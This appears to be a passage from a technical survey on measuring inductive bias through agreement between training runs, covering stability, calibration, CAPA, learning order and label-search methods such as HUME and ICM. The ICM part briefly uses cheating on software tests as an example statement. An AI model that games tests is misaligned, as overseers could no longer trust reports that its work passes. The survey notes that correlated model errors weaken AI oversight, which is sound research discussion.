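These objections count against treating a single score as a measure of alignment. The method is most defensible when researchers compare scores. They can keep the learning algorithm, images, training set size and class proportions the same, and change only which images get which label. Any difference in score beyond sampling error must then come from the relation between the labels and the images. Randomly assigned labels provide the natural baseline.

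The table shows how this comparison deals with the various causes of agreement.

| Cause of a high score | Score for matched random labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The learner has no randomness | 1 | none |
| All training labels are the same | 1 | none |
| One class dominates | raised | reduced |
| Networks barely leave their initialisation | raised | reduced |
| Runs agree on some other hypothesis | near chance | large |
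| Runs recover the hypothesis | near chance | large |

The comparison therefore reveals the first four causes. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, the gap is zero for every hypothesis, which correctly indicates that the score is useless for that learner. The comparison cannot distinguish the last two causes. To do that, researchers need the hypothesis's own labels for the unseen inputs, to check whether the runs predict them.

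Atanov and colleagues drew 20 labellings at random from all possible labellings of the training images, and the agreement scores were close to the chance level of 0.5. They conclude that high-scoring labellings do not make up a large fraction of the total. Taken alone, 20 draws without a high score would still be compatible with a share of up to about 14% at the 95% confidence level. The more serious limitation is that researchers seldom want to know whether a hypothesis scores better than random labels. They usually want to compare background with shape, or colour with size, and all of these may score far above the random baseline.

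The choice of baseline affects the size of the gap. On CIFAR-10, Benoit and colleagues report a score of 0.83 for a hypothesis based on the original classes and 0.63 for a "random" one, which kept the true labels on part of the training images and had random labels on the rest. The true labels probably gave the networks something in common to learn, which would explain why the score was above 0.5. If the baseline had been fully random labels with a score of 0.5, the gap would have been 0.33 instead of 0.20. Benoit and colleagues also use 0.83 as a reference for what an aligned hypothesis should score, reasoning that the algorithm could not otherwise learn it, which again treats learnable hypotheses as aligned ones.

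A higher score may still be some evidence that the algorithm prefers a hypothesis, if the same thing causes both. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) partly supports this idea with experiments on artificial data. When two features both predicted the labels, networks mainly represented one, which tended to be the one that was easier to read off from the untrained network. Easy features also led to more consistent internal representations across runs than hard ones. Ease could therefore make a hypothesis both more reproducible and more likely to be learned over a rival. But the experiments compared internal representations, and networks that represent an input differently can still give it the same label. An easy feature could even suppress a harder one that predicted the labels better.

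A large gap over random labels may also be due more to the images than to the particular algorithm. If the images fall into two distinct groups, almost any learner will generalise on the hypothesis that separates them, and the score will be weak evidence of how one learner's bias differs from another's. Benoit and colleagues addressed this by comparing MLPs and ResNet-18s on the same hypotheses. They selected one on which MLPs had the higher score and another on which ResNet-18s did. If the images and training conditions are the same, the images alone cannot explain why the ranking reverses.

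Architecture may not be the only cause of such a reversal, because the initial weights are also part of the learning algorithm. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* compared 430 models across four kinds of architecture. Training the networks on related tasks first, to give them a bias, reduced the differences between architectures and in some cases removed them.

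## How agreement differs from accuracy, variance and stability

The agreement score is easy to confuse with variance, stability and accuracy. For two classes, it gives the same information as the variance of the predictions between runs. Stability compares runs on different training data, while the agreement score compares runs on the same data. Accuracy depends on the correct labels and the agreement score does not, yet the two are often nearly equal in practice.

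### Variance

Statisticians often split the expected error of a learning algorithm into a bias term and a variance term. The bias term, which is different from inductive bias, measures how far the average prediction is from the correct label. The variance term measures how much predictions from separate runs differ from that average.

Suppose there are two classes, coded 0 and 1, and a share *p* of runs predicts class 1 for an input whose correct label is *y*. The average prediction is *p*, and the probability that a run is wrong is

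(*p* − *y*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The bias term is (*p* − *y*)² and the variance term is *p*(1 − *p*). Two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the variance. Averaging over the unseen inputs gives

AS = 1 − 2 × average variance.

In the earlier example with ten inputs (*p* is 1 for six of them, 0.9 for two and 0.5 for two), the average variance is (6 × 0 + 2 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.068, so the agreement score is 1 − 0.136 = 0.864, as before. Changing the correct label of the six stable inputs changes only the bias term:

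| Correct label of the six stable inputs | Bias term | Variance term | Error | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| class 1 | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.12 | 0.864 |
| class 0 | 0.652 | 0.068 | 0.72 | 0.864 |

Atanov and colleagues describe the agreement score as a measure of the variance term. They point out that this term depends only on the training labels, while the bias term depends mostly on the test labels. Their training images stay fixed, so the variance comes entirely from the random choices in training. Earlier researchers mostly studied how variance changes with model complexity, whereas Atanov and colleagues kept the model the same and changed the labels.

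A strong inductive bias towards the wrong hypothesis produces low variance and a large bias term. If every network classifies birds by the background, the variance is zero and all the error is in the bias term.

### Stability

Turney became interested in repeatability through work in industry. He used decision trees, which classify an input by a series of simple tests, to predict when a manufacturing process would have a low yield. Different batches of data from the same process sometimes produced radically different trees. The engineers lost confidence in the trees, even when Turney could show that they were accurate.

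To measure the problem, Turney borrowed a definition of agreement from Schaffer's unpublished 1992 manuscript. Schaffer defined agreement as the probability that two fixed rules put a randomly drawn input in the same class. For example, the shape and background hypotheses agree on two of the four new bird photographs, so their agreement on those photographs is 0.5. Turney then defined the stability of a learning algorithm as the expected agreement between the rules it learns from two separate samples of the same size.

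| Measure | What it compares | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Schaffer's agreement | two fixed rules | the rules themselves |
| Turney's stability | two rules learned by one algorithm | the training sample |
| Agreement score | two networks trained by one algorithm | the random seed |

An algorithm can have a perfect agreement score and poor stability. Suppose half of all possible training samples lead every run to predict "waterbird" for some photograph, and the other half lead every run to predict "landbird". Two runs on the same sample always agree about this photograph, but two runs on different samples agree only half the time. A nearest-neighbour classifier can behave like this because it has no randomness, but its predictions depend heavily on which examples it stores.

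For neural networks, the difference may be small. Jiang and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images each. Pairs with the same training images but different initial weights agreed on 69.3% of test images, while pairs that differed in both agreed on 65.2%. Different initial weights alone therefore caused most of the disagreement.

#### Which inputs to compare

Turney preferred to measure agreement on inputs drawn evenly from all possible combinations of features, not on inputs like those in the training data. Two rules can agree on every ordinary case because the features they use nearly always occur together. He illustrated this with the story of a philosopher who defined "person" as "featherless biped". The definition fitted everyone the philosopher had met, but then a pupil brought in a plucked chicken, which also fitted the definition.

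The same thing could happen with Waterbirds. If one network classified by shape and another by background, they would agree on about 95% of photographs with the same mix as the training set, but on only 50% of the balanced test set. Runs could therefore get a high agreement score on ordinary photographs even though they had learned different rules. A test set that breaks the link between bird and background is a more practical way to follow Turney's advice than drawing evenly from all possible images, which would not help because almost all of them are meaningless noise.

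Turney also derived limits on the standard deviation of such estimates. For the agreement between two fixed rules, the limit is 0.5/√*n*, where *n* is the number of inputs, so the standard deviation is at most 0.005 with 10,000 inputs. For stability, the limit is 0.5/√*m*, where *m* is the number of times the experimenter splits the data and trains a new pair. Adding inputs does not lower this limit, because in the worst case each pair agrees on every input or on none. The same reasoning applies to the agreement score, so with ten independent pairs of networks the limit is about 0.16 however many test images there are, although real networks probably vary much less.

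#### Strength without direction

A stronger bias leaves the learning algorithm fewer rules to choose from, so it raises stability even if those rules are wrong. Stability and the agreement score can therefore both reflect how strong a bias is, but not whether it favours accurate rules.

Turney suggests that a learner could increase its stability by remembering the rule it learned from the first batch of data and considering it again for the second. This would make the results more repeatable even if the first rule was wrong. He argues that a slight bias away from the correct rule may still be worth having if users value stability as well as accuracy.

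Schaffer used agreement in a different way that does reveal the direction of a bias. In Turney's version of the method, experimenters make artificial training data in which some labels follow one rule and the rest follow a rival. They then measure how well the learned rule agrees with each, and change the mixture until the learner's preference switches. If a network still classifies by background when 70% of the labels on conflicting photographs follow shape, it has a strong bias towards background over shape. Unlike the agreement score, this method tests preference, because it compares what the network learns with two named hypotheses.

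### Accuracy

*Distributional Generalization* reported that networks trained on separate samples disagree at a rate close to their error rate. Jiang and colleagues found that this also roughly holds for networks trained on the same data with different seeds. This was surprising because one would expect networks with identical training data to share many mistakes and so disagree much less.

Their explanation depends on calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. A collection of training runs, called an ensemble, can also make forecasts. If 70% of the runs predict "waterbird" for a photograph, the ensemble gives it a 70% chance of showing a waterbird. The ensemble is calibrated if 70% of the photographs given that chance show waterbirds, and likewise for every other percentage.

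For two classes, the proof is short. Take all the inputs for which a share *p* of runs predicts class 1.

- Two runs disagree on such an input if the first predicts class 1 and the second class 0, or the other way round. The probability is *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*).
- If the ensemble is calibrated, a share *p* of these inputs belongs to class 1, and a run gets each of them wrong with probability 1 − *p*. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, belongs to class 0, and a run gets each of these wrong with probability *p*. The expected error is *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

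Expected disagreement therefore equals expected error for every value of *p*, and so also over the whole test set. This means that average accuracy equals the agreement score (AS).

Suppose 90% of runs predict "waterbird" for each of 100 photographs, of which 90 show waterbirds and 10 show landbirds. On average, two runs disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the photographs. A single run misclassifies on average 9 of the 90 waterbirds and 9 of the 10 landbirds, so its error rate is also 18%. For an individual photograph, the probability of disagreement is always 18%, but the probability of error is 10% for a waterbird and 90% for a landbird. These differences cancel out over the whole set because the predictions are calibrated.

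The result also follows from the decomposition of error. The variance term for these photographs is *p*(1 − *p*), and calibration makes the average bias term equal to it. Calculating the bias term normally requires the correct labels, but under calibration its average can be calculated from the variance.

Jiang and colleagues extended the proof to more than two classes. They also showed that the gap between expected disagreement and expected error cannot exceed a particular measure of calibration error. The table gives their averages over 100 ResNet-18s for each condition.

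| What differed between runs | Test error | Disagreement | Gap | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and initial weights | 0.336 | 0.348 | 0.012 | 0.044 |
| Training data only | 0.341 | 0.354 | 0.013 | 0.049 |
| Initial weights only | 0.337 | 0.307 | 0.030 | 0.098 |
| Order of training images only | 0.335 | 0.302 | 0.033 | 0.101 |

The runs in the last two rows share their training data, so those rows correspond to the agreement score. The score there is about three percentage points higher than accuracy. Runs on the same data share some extra mistakes, but far fewer than one might expect.

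Jiang and colleagues also varied the width and depth of the networks and the batch size. For runs on the same data, test error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate. The two were highly correlated overall, with *R*² generally above 0.85. This dropped to about 0.7 when they considered networks trained with and without data augmentation separately, so part of the overall correlation came from the difference between these two groups.

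The theorem concerns averages over all possible runs, and it remains unexplained why a single pair of networks was usually enough to estimate the error in the experiments. Calibration alone cannot explain this, because an ensemble of two is badly calibrated, with a calibration error of about 0.45. Jiang and colleagues infer that disagreement varies unusually little from one pair to another.

### The objection to estimating accuracy from agreement

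The result is attractive in practice because researchers can measure disagreement without labels. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that using disagreement to estimate error is circular. Researchers can trust the estimate only if the ensemble is calibrated on the data in question, and checking this requires labels, which they could use to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues accepted this point and added it to their final version as a caveat.

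Researchers could avoid the circle by assuming that an ensemble calibrated on one dataset will remain calibrated on others. Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They evaluated the networks on the CIFAR-10 test set and on CINIC-10, which adds downscaled images of the same ten classes from another collection. They started with the images on which the networks agreed most and gradually added those with more disagreement. On both datasets, calibration worsened as disagreement rose, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Calibration is therefore least reliable on the images where an error estimate would be most useful.

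Kirsch and Gal also argue that the theorem is less informative than it looks. The expected disagreement rate is the error that the ensemble would have if the correct labels were drawn at random from its own predictions. This predicted error equals the real one almost immediately under the strong form of calibration that Jiang and colleagues assume. The proof is correct, but it explains why disagreement matches error only by assuming calibration, and Jiang and colleagues leave open why ensembles are calibrated.

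In Kirsch and Gal's own experiments, test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, even as calibration worsened. They conclude that the pattern is real but that the proposed measures of calibration do not explain it.

An agreement score is a reasonable rough estimate of accuracy, and so of whether a hypothesis is learnable, when the labels are ordinary and the test images come from the same source as the training set. The estimate can fail completely when two hypotheses fit the training data. If every run classifies birds by the background, disagreement on the balanced Waterbirds test set is 0% but the error is 50%, because the runs all make the same predictions, and half of those are wrong.

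Disagreement can still match error when the data changes more mildly. Jiang and colleagues used PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches that share seven classes. They trained networks on one kind of picture and tested them on the others. With pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched error except when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, and when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs. The researchers had expected pretraining to make the networks favour the same features and so rarely disagree, but disagreement often matched error more closely in pretrained networks than in networks with random initial weights.

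### Agreement between different architectures

Agreement can help predict accuracy on new data even when the two are not equal. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) compared hundreds of networks with many different architectures, usually at least 150 for each change of dataset. They plotted each network's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on the new data, and did the same for the agreement of pairs of networks. The agreements formed a straight line if and only if the accuracies did, in which case the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept.

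This gives a way to estimate accuracy on unlabelled data. The line has the form

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = *a* · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + *b*,

where Φ⁻¹ is a standard transformation that stretches out percentages near 0 and 100. Researchers can find *a* and *b* from the agreements, which require no labels, and then apply them to accuracy. For CIFAR-10.1, a collection of new photographs that imitates the CIFAR-10 test set, the agreement line had *a* = 0.857 and *b* = −0.205. For a network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, it predicts about 88.6% on CIFAR-10.1. The line fitted to the actual accuracies gives 87.9%.

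The table compares raw agreement with a refined version of this method that also uses each pair's agreement. The last two columns give the average error of each estimate in percentage points.

| New data | Slope for accuracy | Slope for agreement | Fit of agreement line (*R*²) | Error using raw agreement | Error using the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | 0.997 | 5.98 | 1.11 |
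| CIFAR-10 with artificial snow | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.974 | 2.57 | 1.32 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.995 | 8.99 | 1.30 |
| Tissue images (Camelyon17) | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.226 | 6.79 | 5.47 |

Across the ten datasets that Baek and colleagues tested, raw agreement differed from accuracy by between 2.6 and 9.0 points on average. Treating the two as equal is therefore risky on new data, even where they rise and fall together. Researchers using the line method can check it on unlabelled data by seeing whether the agreements form a line. The agreements do not form a line for the tissue images, where the method was off by more than five points.

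The matching lines seem to be specific to neural networks. Baek and colleagues also tried nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests, linear models and several other kinds. The accuracies of these models fell on the same line as the networks' accuracies, but the line for their agreements had a different slope or intercept. The match therefore does not follow from the definitions of agreement and accuracy. Pairs of inaccurate networks also showed the match, so it does not depend on the networks being accurate.

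### Agreement beyond what accuracy explains

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. If each has 90% accuracy and their mistakes are unrelated, they are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduces CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), which measures similarity apart from this effect for language models answering multiple-choice questions.

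The observed agreement, *c*ₒ, is the probability that two models choose the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. For each question, this probability is found by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding up the products.

The agreement expected by chance, *c*ₑ, depends on how good the models are. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the average probabilities that they give to the correct option. If every question has *k* options,

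*c*ₑ = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*k* − 1).

The first part is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong in the same way, if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is then

κₚ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ).

CAPA has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but it estimates chance agreement from the models' accuracy, whereas kappa uses the frequency of each answer. For example, two models that both average 0.8 on questions with four options have an expected agreement of 0.64 + 0.04/3 ≈ 0.653. If their observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is about 0.28. A value of 0 means they agree no more than two unrelated models with the same accuracy would.

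CAPA would be a poor replacement for the agreement score because it removes the agreement that comes from being right. If all runs learn a hypothesis perfectly, the score is supposed to detect that agreement, but CAPA discounts all of it and becomes 0/0. CAPA also requires the correct answers. It is suited to checking whether models make the same mistakes.

*Great Models Think Alike* applied CAPA to 130 language models, all from before February 2025, on two collections of difficult questions. It sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar even after the correction for accuracy, which means that their remaining mistakes were more often the same. The cause is unclear. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and it was stronger in models trained to follow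 instructions. Because errors can coincide even when models come from different developers, a shared answer is not independent confirmation that the answer is right.

### A shared order of learning

Separate networks can resemble each other throughout training as well as at the end. Hacohen and colleagues trained 27 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in a thousand classes, and recorded which images each network classified correctly after every pass through the data. For each image, they calculated the share of networks that got it right.

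For each image, the share of networks that classified it correctly tended to be near 0 or 1. If the networks had learned different images first, most images would have had a share close to the average accuracy at that stage. After a few passes through the training data, all the networks classified the same small set of images correctly and got most of the others wrong. As training continued, they learned the remaining images in much the same order.

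To compare groups of networks, Hacohen and colleagues averaged each image's share over the course of training, so images that networks learn early score higher. The correlation was 0.99 between two separate groups of ResNet-50s, 0.97 between ResNet-50 and another architecture, DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and the older AlexNet. AlexNet's final error rate was 45%, compared with 24% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned others.

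The shared order disappeared with some other data. Hacohen and colleagues trained 100 networks on artificial striped patterns, in 12 overlapping classes that differed in colour and orientation. The networks learned the task, but in different orders, and became more alike only near the end. Networks that had to separate two heavily overlapping clouds of random points behaved almost independently. When the experimenters gave photographs of small mammals random labels, the networks memorised all the training labels, but each in its own order.

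The learning order that neural networks share comes from the combination of the networks and natural images, not from the images alone. AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, learned CIFAR-10 images in an order that correlated only 0.35 with the neural networks' order. When AdaBoost used features extracted by a pretrained network, its accuracy rose considerably, but the correlation fell to 0.05.

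Hacohen and colleagues also gave the trained ResNet-50s images that belonged to none of the classes they had learned, including photographs of indoor scenes, computer-generated pictures and random noise. No answer could be correct, so accuracy had no meaning, but the networks still agreed more often than they would by chance. Agreement was higher for images that were more natural and more like the training set.

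The similarity between architectures is another reason to compare them on the same labels. If ResNet-50, DenseNet and AlexNet learn the same photographs early, they probably share much of their inductive bias on natural images, so a high score for any one of them may reflect that shared bias.

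## Agreement on human, random and automatically discovered labels

Most evidence that different architectures share an inductive bias comes from labels people chose, such as animals and vehicles. These are a tiny fraction of the possible hypotheses, and networks may learn many others just as well. Atanov and colleagues compared agreement scores for human and random labels on the same images, then searched for other hypotheses with high scores.

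### Human and random labels

Atanov and colleagues used 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs for training and held out 5,000. They made 20 human hypotheses by picking at random from the 252 ways to choose five of the ten original classes to set against the other five. They compared these with 20 random labellings. With a ResNet-18, the human hypotheses had agreement scores of about 0.85, and the random labellings scored close to the chance level of 0.5.

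The same gap appeared with two other architectures, an MLP and a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts each image into small patches and relates them to one another. Both scored lower than the ResNet-18 on human labels. Atanov and colleagues attribute this to the ResNet-18's convolutional design, which suits small image datasets.

With fewer training images, the scores for human labels fell. Atanov and colleagues had expected this, because chance affects training more when there is little data. The scores for random labels rose instead, perhaps because the networks' weights barely changed from their initial values. Human and random labels could still be told apart, but a given score is less informative when the training set is small.

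### How the search works

There are far too many labellings to try one at a time, so Atanov and colleagues changed a hypothesis gradually to raise its score. They represented the hypothesis by a neural network, called the task network, which gives each image a probability of belonging to class 1, and they changed the hypothesis by changing the network's weights. In principle, this representation excludes few hypotheses, since networks can fit even random labels.

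The search repeats the following cycle:

1. Start two new networks with different random weights.
2. Take a batch of 512 images and measure how closely the two networks' predictions match.
3. Train both networks for one step on the task network's labels for that batch.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new images, for up to 50 batches.
5. Calculate how a small change to each weight of the task network would have affected the agreement in step 2.
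6. Adjust the task network's weights to increase the agreement, and discard the two inner networks.

Fifty batches contain 25,600 images, so the inner networks never see the same image twice. Each batch can therefore serve as unseen data before the networks train on it.

Step 5 is the most demanding. The task network affects agreement only through the labels it supplies, so the calculation has to trace the effect of those labels through every later training step. For example, if shifting the labels of blue-sky pictures slightly towards class 1 would make the inner networks' later predictions more alike, the search adjusts the task network in that direction.

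This calculation works only if small changes in the weights have small effects. Atanov and colleagues therefore trained the inner networks on the task network's probabilities instead of definite labels. They also measured agreement by cross-entropy, which depends on how confident the predictions are, rather than by counting matches. To save memory, they used a simpler optimiser and recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them all. The search took about 24 hours and could run on one graphics processor with 40 GB of memory.

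The resulting approximation had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the full agreement score. Even with a high correlation, a search can exploit flaws in the quantity it maximises. To check for this, Atanov and colleagues converted the discovered hypotheses into definite labels and trained new networks on them for the full 100 passes, and the agreement scores were still high.

### Keeping the hypotheses different

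When Atanov and colleagues repeated the search from different starting weights, they tended to get similar hypotheses or even the same one. To measure this, they defined the similarity of two hypotheses *τ*₁ and *τ*₂ as

sim(*τ*₁, *τ*₂) = max{share of images with matching labels, share with different labels}.

Taking the maximum makes the class names irrelevant and means the lowest possible value is 0.5. In the example with ten bird photographs, shape and background give the same label to eight, so their similarity is 0.8.

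To find many different hypotheses at once, Atanov and colleagues used a single network to turn every image into a point on a sphere, usually in 32 dimensions. Any flat cut through the centre of the sphere divides the images into two classes, and so defines a hypothesis. The search then maximises

average agreement score − *λ* · *L*,

where *L* is larger when the points are bunched together, and *λ* sets how much this matters. If the points are evenly spread, two perpendicular cuts give hypotheses with a similarity of about 0.5. On a globe, for instance, half the points in the northern hemisphere are also in the eastern hemisphere. Spreading the points also prevents the trivial solution of putting every image in the same class, because the points cannot all lie on one side of a cut.

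Atanov and colleagues took 32 perpendicular cuts and obtained 32 hypotheses with an average similarity of 0.51. The search required low similarity, so the more surprising result is that so many different hypotheses had scores comparable to those of human labels.

### What the search found

Some of the discovered hypotheses seem to depend on colour. One put images with blue sky or water in one class and orange images in the other. Others were harder to understand, especially when the search used more dimensions. Atanov and colleagues published a set of these as an online quiz where visitors try to guess the labels of new images. Networks learned these hypotheses consistently enough to reach an agreement score of about 0.88, although people would probably do little better than chance on the quiz.

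Atanov and colleagues also looked for the human hypotheses among the discovered ones. Every possible cut is a hypothesis, so they could not list them all. Instead, they found the cut closest to each human hypothesis. For most human hypotheses, even the closest cut had fairly low similarity. Similarity rose with the number of dimensions, but some increase is expected because a flat cut can produce more labellings in more dimensions.

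Pretraining with SimCLR, a method that uses no labels, noticeably increased the overlap between discovered and human hypotheses. SimCLR trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture, including copies with changed colours, so the outputs carry less information about colour. When the task network received these outputs instead of raw pixels, the discovered hypotheses depended less on colour and more on content. For example, one class contained vehicles against various backgrounds.

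The inner networks still trained on raw pixels, without SimCLR, so the pretraining changed which high-scoring hypotheses the search found but not the scores they would get. The discovered hypotheses therefore reflect the design of the search as well as the inductive bias of the networks. If a hypothesis is missing from the collection, that is not evidence that networks cannot learn it.

Atanov and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and compared their predictions on random noise and on eight other datasets, including textures, satellite images and house numbers. For ResNet-18 and MLP, the discovered hypotheses had the advantage that their scores barely changed on these unfamiliar images. The scores of human labels varied much more, perhaps because colour patterns occur in almost any image, whereas animals and vehicles do not.

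### Labels from untrained networks

Atanov and colleagues also obtained scores of about 0.85 without a search, by taking hypotheses from untrained networks, although they caution that this depends on how the weights are initialised. The main benefit of the search is therefore variety, since the untrained networks' hypotheses were more alike than those the search found, with an average similarity of 0.68.

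Human hypotheses are also fairly similar to one another. If the ten classes are the same size, any two different five-five splits of them have a similarity of either 0.6 or 0.8, and the average is 0.64.

| Source of labels | Agreement score with ResNet-18 | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | close to 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Human classes, five against five | about 0.85 | 0.64 (calculated) |
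| Untrained networks | about 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Search | about 0.85 | 0.51 |

Atanov and colleagues tried to build a varied collection from untrained networks by keeping a network only if its labels had a similarity below 0.55 to those of every network already kept. The number of networks they had to generate soon became impractically large, and the agreement scores were slightly lower than those from the search.

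### Comparing architectures on more hypotheses

Human labels can make two architectures look more alike than they are. The scores of ResNet-18 and MLP had a correlation of 0.8 across the human hypotheses, which suggests that the same hypotheses are easy for both to learn. When Atanov and colleagues added the hypotheses discovered with ResNet-18, the correlation fell to 0.17, and some of these hypotheses had high scores with ResNet-18 but much lower ones with MLP. The scores of MLP and ViT, however, corresponded well across all the groups of hypotheses.

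The correlation fell partly because of how the hypotheses were chosen. The search selected them for their high scores with ResNet-18 and ignored their scores with MLP, so they were likely to include hypotheses that suit only ResNet-18. The correlation of 0.17 is therefore not an estimate of how similar the two architectures are over all hypotheses, but it does show that human labels can hide large differences between them. The earlier finding that ResNet-50, DenseNet and AlexNet learn photographs in much the same order is also limited, because it concerned human classes and all three networks are convolutional.

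### A single green pixel

To show that a hypothesis can be easy for a network but obscure to a person, Atanov and colleagues labelled each image by how green it was at one chosen pixel position. The threshold put half the images in each class. The agreement score was about 0.98, higher than for the human hypotheses, and accuracy on unseen images was 0.96.

Such high accuracy means the hypothesis was learnable as well as reproducible. Atanov and colleagues also checked that the network used the chosen pixel. Accuracy hardly changed when they replaced all the other pixels with random noise, but it fell to 0.5 when they randomly changed only the chosen pixel.

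If two networks each misclassify 4% of images but disagree on only 2%, they must both be wrong on 3%, so about three-quarters of each network's mistakes are shared. Agreement can therefore somewhat overstate accuracy, even for a hypothesis that networks learn almost perfectly.

A person looking at the two classes would probably see no pattern. A high agreement score therefore does not indicate whether a hypothesis is meaningful or useful to people.

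### Human labels with low scores

Human labels do not always score highly. Atanov and colleagues repeated the search on Tiny ImageNet, a scaled-down version of ImageNet. All the discovered hypotheses scored above 0.8, but human hypotheses, which divided the original classes into two groups, scored below 0.65. The inequality between agreement and accuracy implies that networks trained on these human labels could not have averaged more than 82.5% accuracy on unseen images.

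Atanov and colleagues suggest that closely related classes cause the low scores. A random division can put two similar kinds of animal on opposite sides, and the networks then have to learn a fine distinction between them. If this arbitrary grouping explains the low scores, a more natural division might score higher. The result still means that a researcher could not identify human labels by looking for the highest scores.

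### Recovering human labels

Atanov and colleagues point out that a search could maximise accuracy directly instead of agreement. It would have to choose labels for the unseen images as well as the training images, whereas the agreement score needs only training labels. Gadetsky and Brbić (2023) developed such a method, HUME, in *The Pursuit of Human Labeling* to recover the classes that people would use.

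HUME uses representations, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained network produces to describe each image. Gadetsky and Brbić argue that human classes are usually easy to separate in any good representation, while a spurious hypothesis may be easy to separate in only one. HUME therefore uses two representations. The first usually comes from a network pretrained without labels on the same dataset, and the second from a large model such as DINOv2.

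The method starts with a hypothesis that is a simple function of the first representation. It then trains a linear classifier on some of the images, using the second representation and the hypothesis's labels. It tests the classifier on the other images and adjusts the hypothesis to reduce the error. An additional term rewards a balanced division, because otherwise the hypothesis could give every image the same label, which a classifier could predict perfectly.

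Among the labellings that HUME produced on CIFAR-10, the error correlated with the distance from the human labels at 0.93. Gadetsky and Brbić ran the method 100 times and combined the results by majority vote. The table shows the percentage of test images that each method labelled correctly, after matching the discovered classes to the human ones. CIFAR-100-20 has 20 broad classes.

| Method | Human labels used? | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100-20 |
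|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, first representation | yes | 88.9 | 89.5 | 72.5 |
| K-means clustering, both representations | no | 77.1 | 81.4 | 51.3 |
| HUME with DINOv2 | no | 93.2 | 89.2 | 56.7 |

HUME beat the supervised classifier on STL-10, but the comparison favours HUME because the classifier had no access to DINOv2. Clustering is a fairer comparison because it used both representations. HUME still beat clustering when Gadetsky and Brbić kept the test images out of the search, scoring 90.8%, 88.4% and 55.5%. HUME also requires researchers to know the number of classes and roughly how large each one is.

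HUME's objective differs from the agreement score in two ways. It compares predictions with the hypothesis's own labels, so it tests whether the hypothesis is learnable, not just reproducible. It also uses two representations to reduce the influence of any one network's inductive bias, whereas Atanov and colleagues wanted their hypotheses to reveal that bias. The green pixel hypothesis, for example, would probably have a high error under HUME, because a general representation of an image is unlikely to record the colour of one pixel.

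Using two representations does not exclude every spurious hypothesis. If both represent the background as clearly as the bird, HUME's objective does not favour labels based on the bird. The method works to the extent that pretrained networks represent the categories people use and differ in their other biases. *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer* (2024) also addresses the problem of inferring human labels, using representations from foundation models, large models trained on broad collections of data.

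### Searching for labels with a language model

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) seek a way to train models on tasks that are too difficult for people to label reliably. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), assigns labels such as "true" and "false" to a set of statements without using any correct answers. It searches for labels that are coherent, as measured by a pretrained language model.

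The main part of its score is mutual predictability. For each statement *x*ᵢ, the model sees all the other statements with their labels and gives a probability for the current label *y*ᵢ. The score adds up the logarithms of these probabilities:

*P*(*D*) = Σᵢ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all other labelled statements).

Giving every statement the same label could make this score high, so Wen and colleagues subtract a penalty for logical contradictions. The full score is *U*(*D*) = *α* · *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*), where *I*(*D*) counts the contradictions and *α* is a weight.

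Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and a similar pair about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. There are 16 ways to label the four statements true or false, but only four make exactly one statement in each pair true. Of these, one favours honesty and cheating, and another favours lying and correct code. In both, the labels in one pair do not help to predict those in the other. The remaining two are consistent across the pairs, but a model that has learned what "harmless" means will give more probability to the one that favours honesty and correct code.

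ICM cannot check every labelling of thousands of statements. It starts with a few random labels, typically eight, then repeatedly picks a statement, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score. It sometimes also keeps changes that lower the score, which helps it escape poor labellings, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

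Wen and colleagues then trained models on the labels and tested the models on new examples. Models trained on ICM's labels judged solutions to mathematical problems with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for models trained on correct labels. For recognising common misconceptions, the accuracies were 90.9% and 92.0%. For judging which of two answers is more helpful and harmless, models trained on ICM's labels had 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for models trained on labels from individual human annotators.

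| | Agreement search | HUME | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
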